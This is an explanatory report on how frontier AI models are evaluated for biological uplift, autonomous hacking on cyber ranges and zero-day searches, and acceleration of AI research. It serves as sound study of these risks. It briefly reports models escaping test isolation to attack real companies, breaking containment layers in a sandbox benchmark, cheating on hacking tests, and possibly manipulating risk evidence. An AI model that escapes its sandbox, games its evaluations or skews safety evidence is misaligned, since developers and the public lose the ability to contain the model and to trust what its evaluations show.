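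The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments and no help from staff. Half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

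The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows this result alongside others from the two trials.

| Task | Measure | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight sets of computer problems | Average accuracy | about 5% | just over 17% | about 3.5 |
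| DNA design by computer | Average score | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology questions | Average score | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | People who succeeded | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | People who succeeded | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The interval for the last row runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

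Other evidence from the trial points to a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A statistical model that combined the results across tasks gave an estimated ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The findings make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for tasks like these, but they are compatible with either a doubling or no benefit.

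### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

The laboratory result surprised many people because the models had done so well on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's o3, which was used in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Unlike the specialists who write such questions, a novice may describe a problem badly and fail to recognise a wrong answer.

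The computer trial, which involved no laboratory work, showed part of the same problem. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so some of the models' knowledge did not make it into the novices' answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been easier for a model to interpret than a novice's description. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

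A common explanation for the rest of the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. But more than half the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists should not rely on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

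The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. Part of that task required only analysis, as participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied list. The original study counted 56 people with models as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56, a rate that had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

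The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, about half of those who requested materials failed before manual skill could decide the outcome. This matters for forecasting because better models can remove analytical errors much more easily than they can teach manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. A new trial might therefore show a larger effect, and one is needed to establish whether better advice leads to more finished experiments.

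### What the trials leave out

Researchers must ethically use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous work, and some of these substitutes make success easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, complete the full tasks and combine them, all while avoiding detection. Planning trials leave out the physical work altogether.

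Other limitations could have made the danger look smaller than it is. The laboratory participants had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, and could not study the subject at home, while a determined attacker could spend a year on it. The participants also had only four hours of training in using language models, so people with more practice might have got more from the same models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the effect, but nearly all their participants had very little experience. A finding about novices is therefore weak evidence about trained biologists working outside their specialty, who may need less help to become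 dangerous.

The most persistent problem is that models change faster than trials can finish. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants could use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version so that everyone in a group receives the same treatment. This makes the result easier to interpret but means it will describe an older model. Letting participants switch keeps the trial more current, but makes it less clear what the trial measured.

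The same guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 435 people in each group at the usual level and about 740 at the stricter one. A high standard of proof is sensible when a company claims its product helps people, but it is poorly suited to safety decisions, where missing a real danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm. The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful for these decisions than whether the result is significant, because it shows how large an effect the trial has not ruled out.

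Trials also need a valid comparison group. People in a control group may secretly use AI, which would make the model look less helpful than it is. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory's internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Such use will become harder to prevent as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and laboratory software. The ordinary resources available to control groups will also keep changing, which makes ratios from different years hard to compare.

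### How companies have used null and unclear results

Amazon's case was the simplest because its trial found an effect that met the company's own definition of material uplift. Before wider release, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had improved the radiological plans, and updated its content filters. It then repeated the tests, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is how a framework is supposed to work, but the retest shows only that the safeguards reduced the help people received, not that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

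Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4 was less clear. The company could not rule out that the model gave novices significant help, so it released the model under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the biological tests then in use did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. It still considered the precaution largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible but could not confirm it or rule it out. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High.

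Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, used an unclear trial result to support a release. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus. Ten used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi users 6.6, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

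Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial could not establish this because it had no internet-only group for comparison. It was designed to assess Beam's marginal risk, but it was too small to reveal much about that either. With one nonzero score among ten people, the share of such users who would score above zero could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The zeros suggest that most untrained people get little useful help in five hours, but an attacker can take much longer.

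Question sets and trials can suggest very different levels of risk. The trial's results might reassure a company, but Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models that Reflection AI compared and well above the experts' reference score of 31%. Reflection AI used both the test and the trial, along with tests of refusals and other evidence, and rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited". It acknowledged that the trial was small and had no laboratory component, and said that it had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

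Anthropic followed the "cannot rule out" rule. Under Reflection AI's marginal-risk approach, however, a company can release a model if it finds no sign that the model is more dangerous than those already available. A small trial is less likely to detect added danger, so the company should decide in advance how large an effect its trial must be able to exclude.

Any such limit has to connect the uplift ratio to harm, and harm may not rise in proportion to uplift. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial found no sign of an effect that large. But its range applies to the models available that summer, and a company deciding whether to release a model now would need to repeat the trial with current ones.

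## Autonomous tasks: measuring hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test than work on biological weapons because all of it can happen on computers. Evaluators can copy the real target onto an isolated machine, give a model some tools and a goal, and let it work alone for hours or days. A program then checks whether the model succeeded, often by looking for a "flag", a secret string that the model can read only after breaking in, so nobody has to judge whether a plan would have worked. The isolation needs to be good because models have escaped from such tests and attacked real companies.

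### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Evaluators borrowed their first hacking tests from capture-the-flag competitions for human hackers, where each puzzle is a small program or website with a deliberate weakness. Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to sort by difficulty, which suited them to early testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it has made its tests harder since 2023 to keep up with the models, moving from conversations to puzzles and then to longer attacks. By April 2026 it had 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the Expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% that month and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

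AISI also expresses results on narrow tasks as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The February estimate allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, far fewer than a patient attacker could use.

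OpenAI used an internal set of puzzles and a public test called CVE-Bench to assess the High level in cybersecurity, but had retired both by the time it released GPT-6 Astra because models had saturated them. Harder puzzles would have solved only part of the problem. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that puzzles are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. Someone solving a puzzle also knows that a weakness exists, which someone searching for a zero-day doesn't.

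### Building attacks from known flaws

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then exposed to whoever writes a working attack, or exploit. Tests of the ability to write exploits for flaws revealed this way use real software. A zero-day attack requires finding a flaw and then turning it into an exploit, and these tests cover the second step.

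ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix. A program checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run code of the attacker's choice. A model that demonstrates eight of the 16 scores 50% for that flaw, and one that runs its own code scores 100%. The score pools five attempts, so one full success is enough for 100%.

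Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score, meaning that Astra may have seen material about these flaws, or similar ones, during training. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from the same period and used it to take control. Recalling known flaws would help an attacker whose target was years out of date, but it doesn't show that Astra could have exploited a flaw nobody had written about.

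OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces the figures from OpenAI's launch. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running code, which may not pool attempts as generously as the original score did. The gap between the two models is more informative than the drop. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on these unfamiliar flaws. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, although the task was to exploit known flaws.

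The table gives results from these and OpenAI's other automated tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known V8 flaws | 41 | — | 100% |
| ExploitBench, replacement set | Exploit V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 20 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 869 | 30.3% | 42.4% |
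| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in the components that run web pages' code | 183 | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 262 | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some of OpenAI's internal systems | 22 | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Astra's improvement is modest on some tests and very large on others. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, and even Astra failed more than half of its challenges. SRE-Bench first appeared in an OpenAI system card with Astra, which solved about 260 of the 262 challenges when given four attempts at each. The benchmark's programs were private, so contamination is unlikely to explain the score. SRE-Bench is already too easy to be a useful test of the next model.

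Capturing a flag proves that a model got in, but not how. ExploitGym therefore uses an AI judge to check whether the model exploited the intended flaw or took a shortcut. OpenAI found that SEC-Bench Pro's public grader could not reliably tell the difference, so it added an agent that checks whether fixing the intended flaw would stop the attack. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

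Of the six tests, Sandbox Bench comes closest to measuring the risk that a model will break out of its developer's own systems. All but one of the software flaws involved are zero-days. Astra beat four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the fourteen tools that read files and one of the three filters on network traffic. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on any of these for its security, because further barriers surround them. The test shows which first barriers need work, but not whether Astra could get through all the barriers in succession.

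### Simulated company networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or machine. To steal a company's research, the attacker may also have to find out what else is on the network, acquire passwords, move between machines and recover from mistakes. AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out such attacks without human help.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and AISI published the result in April 2026. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI attributes such gains largely to general progress in programming and working independently, not to training in hacking. If so, a developer could make a model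 much better at hacking without intending to, and would need to run these tests on every strong model.

| Results published | Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
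| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before May. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers the May results, reports three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones instead of two. The difference shows how much a score out of ten can vary.

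Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer released it as an open-weight model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. At a rate of one success in ten attempts, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeated attempts can also be very cheap. The Decoder reports AISI's costs for a 100-million-token range run as about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

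The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find, and the network has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. AISI planned to build harder networks with defensive software and people or systems that respond to attacks in real time.

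Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, has some of these defences. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the research section in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones, which suggests that Zero Energy is much harder.

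*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Comparing the five months with the five hours is misleading, because building a test and passing it are different tasks. It would be better to compare the model with a team of human hackers on the same network.

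AISI was most surprised that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges, where a planted attack route may have made it unnecessary.

A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. The models started without login details and were supposed to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold in the network. The result is still useful because real attackers often begin with a foothold, for example by buying a stolen password, but it provides little evidence about whether the models could get in from outside. AISI plans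 to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The twelve successes in twelve runs are also limited evidence about other companies. If the runs are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably succeed at least 74% of the time on Zero Energy. But every run attacked the same network, with the same mistakes in it. To estimate how many companies' networks the model could take over, AISI would need to test it on many different ones.

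### Searching for zero-days in real software

The number of software flaws reported after a model's release is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's ability to find them, as Epoch AI found when it reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for general release and had given selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

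Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply, but Anthropic's programme cost more than $100 million, and spending that much on the search would uncover more flaws with almost any tool. Sceptics point out that no catastrophe has occurred, but this is also weak evidence, since attackers may need time to use a new ability and victims may need longer to notice.

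Evaluators avoid this problem by choosing the target themselves and watching one model work on it. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra as it searched for unknown flaws in widely used software, including a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and verify results, but they could not offer ideas, point to a promising part of the code or stop Astra from pursuing a dead end, all of which people do in ordinary AI-assisted security research.

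Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack could run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a malicious file. Astra also took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. An attacker would first need that ordinary access, perhaps through an attack like the one on the browser. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and has not named the products.

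Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, gave Astra a much larger set of real targets. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's successes included taking control of a widely used database system and altering text messages on an up-to-date phone without the necessary permission. Astra also cost about a third as much per success as GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

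Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The labels are Irregular's predictions, and Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that people and models may find different challenges difficult. Seven Elite challenges are too few to establish a firm limit on the models' ability. If they are a fair sample, zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 40%.

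Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which keeps malicious web pages away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

### Whether Astra met the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. That conclusion depends on how the threshold is worded. A model can meet it either by developing zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

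OpenAI's summary of its finding, published on 1 September, follows the first route but loosens "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". The browser test fits the looser wording better, because the experts had to tell Astra that its first success was on a weaker target. This seems a minor departure, since Astra got no technical help and an attacker would have learned the same thing by trying the exploit on an ordinary browser.

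The threshold's requirement of "many" hardened systems is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI says it supervised several long searches but gives results for only two targets, so readers can't tell how often Astra failed. Irregular tested far more targets, and Astra beat none of the fully hardened ones. These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things under different conditions. OpenAI showed that Astra can break through strong protection at least sometimes when it has web access, dozens of assistants and enough time, while Irregular measured how often it succeeded across a wide range of systems without access to the public internet. OpenAI's kind of evidence would be enough if the threshold required *any* hardened system, but it requires many, and the evidence of breadth so far mostly concerns softer targets.

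Neither company defines "hardened" precisely enough to settle the matter. Most people would call a browser's official release hardened, but Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for something stricter. The threshold also mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and OpenAI does not explain how its results cover them.

Zero Energy provides better evidence for the second route. The models received one objective, found their own way through a network that followed many standard security practices, and devised new techniques to do it. AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The router error weakens the claim that the target was hardened, but it does not account for the original research the models did after reaching the internal systems. AISI published this evidence three months after OpenAI made its decision. The evidence OpenAI had published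 by September clearly justified "cannot rule out", but the stronger conclusion depended on reading "many" generously.

### What the tests cannot show about defended organisations

Nobody tried to stop the model in any of AISI's published network tests. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team to watch for intruders, cut off machines or change passwords. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, only 19% of complete attacks would escape notice (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, 72% would. A perfect score on an undefended range is consistent with either detection rate, and defenders who notice an attack must still react before it finishes.

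Repeated attempts are also riskier in a defended network than on a cyber range, where a failed attempt wastes only the money spent on tokens. In a defended network, a failure can alert the security team, which may then close the route that the next attempt would have used.

Irregular's shorter tasks include tests of how well models evade detection. Astra averaged 52% on these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. This may mean that models are improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. But one set of tasks is weak evidence, and a range that doesn't penalize noise does not reward a model for avoiding detection.

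Other differences could make real organisations either harder or easier to attack. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off in Zero Energy because they did not work well in the simulation, and its software lacked the latest fixes. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, forgotten old machines or employees for an attacker to trick. A larger network gives an attacker more to search through but also more ways in. The test measured whether the models could gain an administrator's powers, which is a long way into an attack, but not whether they could keep their access, steal data unnoticed or cause lasting damage.

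AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. That is right for what the models can do on this range, but the range may overstate their chances against a company with active defenders. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, though they are relevant to anyone who steals the model or gets past its protections.

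DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a programme to try frontier models in the UK government's own cyber defence, on the grounds that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. The programme can show how much the models help defenders with real systems. Measuring an attacker's chances would require a cyber range with a working security team, where the model loses its access when the team catches it.

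## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Frameworks set thresholds for models that speed up AI research because faster research could lead to harm, even though it harms nobody directly. Anthropic's threshold covers several fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests only for AI research, where it expects models to be strong and finds their ability easier to assess. It also warns that faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

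Safeguards might then arrive too late. The results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, for example, came out six months after it ended. If AI progress became twice as fast, models would advance in that time as much as they used to in a year. Automated researchers could help developers build better safeguards, but some of the work would not speed up much, because volunteers still need weeks in a laboratory and hospitals still have to install software fixes. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

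### Why doubling researchers' output does not double progress

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold each include a test of how fast AI is progressing and a test of whether a model could replace human researchers. OpenAI's speed test requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling. OpenAI promises more than Anthropic when its threshold is reached, because it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's High level, equivalent to giving every researcher a good engineering assistant, is far below both thresholds.

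Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the effective-compute gain between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the newer model using the older model's methods, with about three months to adapt them. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, threefold from compute and threefold from methods. Doubling the pace raises the year's gain to 81-fold.

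If compute still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3). AI that contributes only through better methods must therefore triple the pace at which methods improve to double the overall pace of progress.

Researchers themselves would have to speed up even more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. They need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed does not double their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If AI multiplies research labour by L and the compute for experiments follows its usual path, methods improve √L times as fast. In Anthropic's example, where compute and methods each contribute half the normal progress, this gives:

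overall pace = (1 + √L) / 2

| Research labour | Pace of improvement in methods | Overall pace | Effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 9-fold |
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 14-fold |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× | 27-fold |
| 9× | 3× | 2× (Anthropic's threshold) | 81-fold |
| 81× | 9× | 5× (OpenAI's Critical pace) | about 59,000-fold |

Doubling researchers' output raises the overall pace by only about a fifth. Cotra adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining a doubled pace takes ever more labour. Allowing for this and for uncertainty about inputs other than labour, she estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need to be about ten times as productive to sustain that pace.

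The square root is an assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, even a ninefold increase in labour would not double the pace, and a company could automate most of its researchers' work without crossing the pace threshold.

### Research tasks

The most direct way to test a model's research ability is to give it research tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real research bugs, and it solved 32 (78%). With so few bugs, the model's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%. Fixing bugs is a useful part of a research engineer's job, but a test built from known bugs doesn't measure whether the model can notice that something is wrong or decide whether the experiment was worth running.

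Choosing experiments well matters because compute limits the benefit of faster labour. If a model's better choices made the compute for experiments go twice as far, methods in Cotra's simple model would improve about 1.4 times as fast, even with nobody working any faster.

In Anthropic's own research sessions, its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news.

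Developers can use task-based tests to rule out automated research only while models fail them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that models had saturated the company's best task-based tests by the summer. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures time horizons on software tasks, as AISI does for hacking. It times human experts on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate changes with the time the experts took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 27 hours itself, and an employer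 could not rely on it for jobs of that length because it would fail half of them.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it had measured, but warned that its suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. METR added harder tasks for its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. It also finds that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

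Measuring longer horizons takes a lot of skilled work. Two specialists who each complete fifty 32-hour tasks work 3,200 hours in total, and by the time they finish, the tasks may be too easy for newer models.

The models did much worse when METR gave them work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

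These failures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that a model often picks a better next step than a researcher. Someone choosing the next step usually knows what question the research session is meant to answer, but a model designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. A company could automate much of its research with models that can't make that decision, as long as people kept choosing the questions, but it couldn't replace its whole research staff.

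### Staff surveys and lines of code

Task suites can't measure how much faster a company is working, because its researchers may use a strong model badly or spend the time saved waiting for experiments. So companies also ask their staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, gentic.news reports. In the simple model above, a fourfold increase in output would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

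*My picture of the present in AI*, written outside the company before the model's announcement, gave a far lower estimate of about 1.6 times for the speed-up in research engineering, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The two figures partly measure different things, since someone can produce four times as much by adding work of little value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. It also urges Anthropic to state its own view of the speed-up precisely, even if the company can't publish all the evidence.

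In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate the speedup from AI. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

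Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but the counts are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which the company believes overstates the true gain in productivity. A July analysis by METR (2026) shows that this rise is consistent with very different speed-ups in coding. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work in research, engineers will shift their time to that work, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If extra code is valuable in itself, a much smaller speed-up could lead them to write eight times as much.

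### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let its staff use Anthropic's models for free.

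METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

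An index like this also needs a consistent scale. If a one-point gain is easier to achieve at the top of the scale than lower down, progress will appear to speed up when it hasn't.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had influenced its start in late 2025. Readers cannot check that attribution because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers move faster, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

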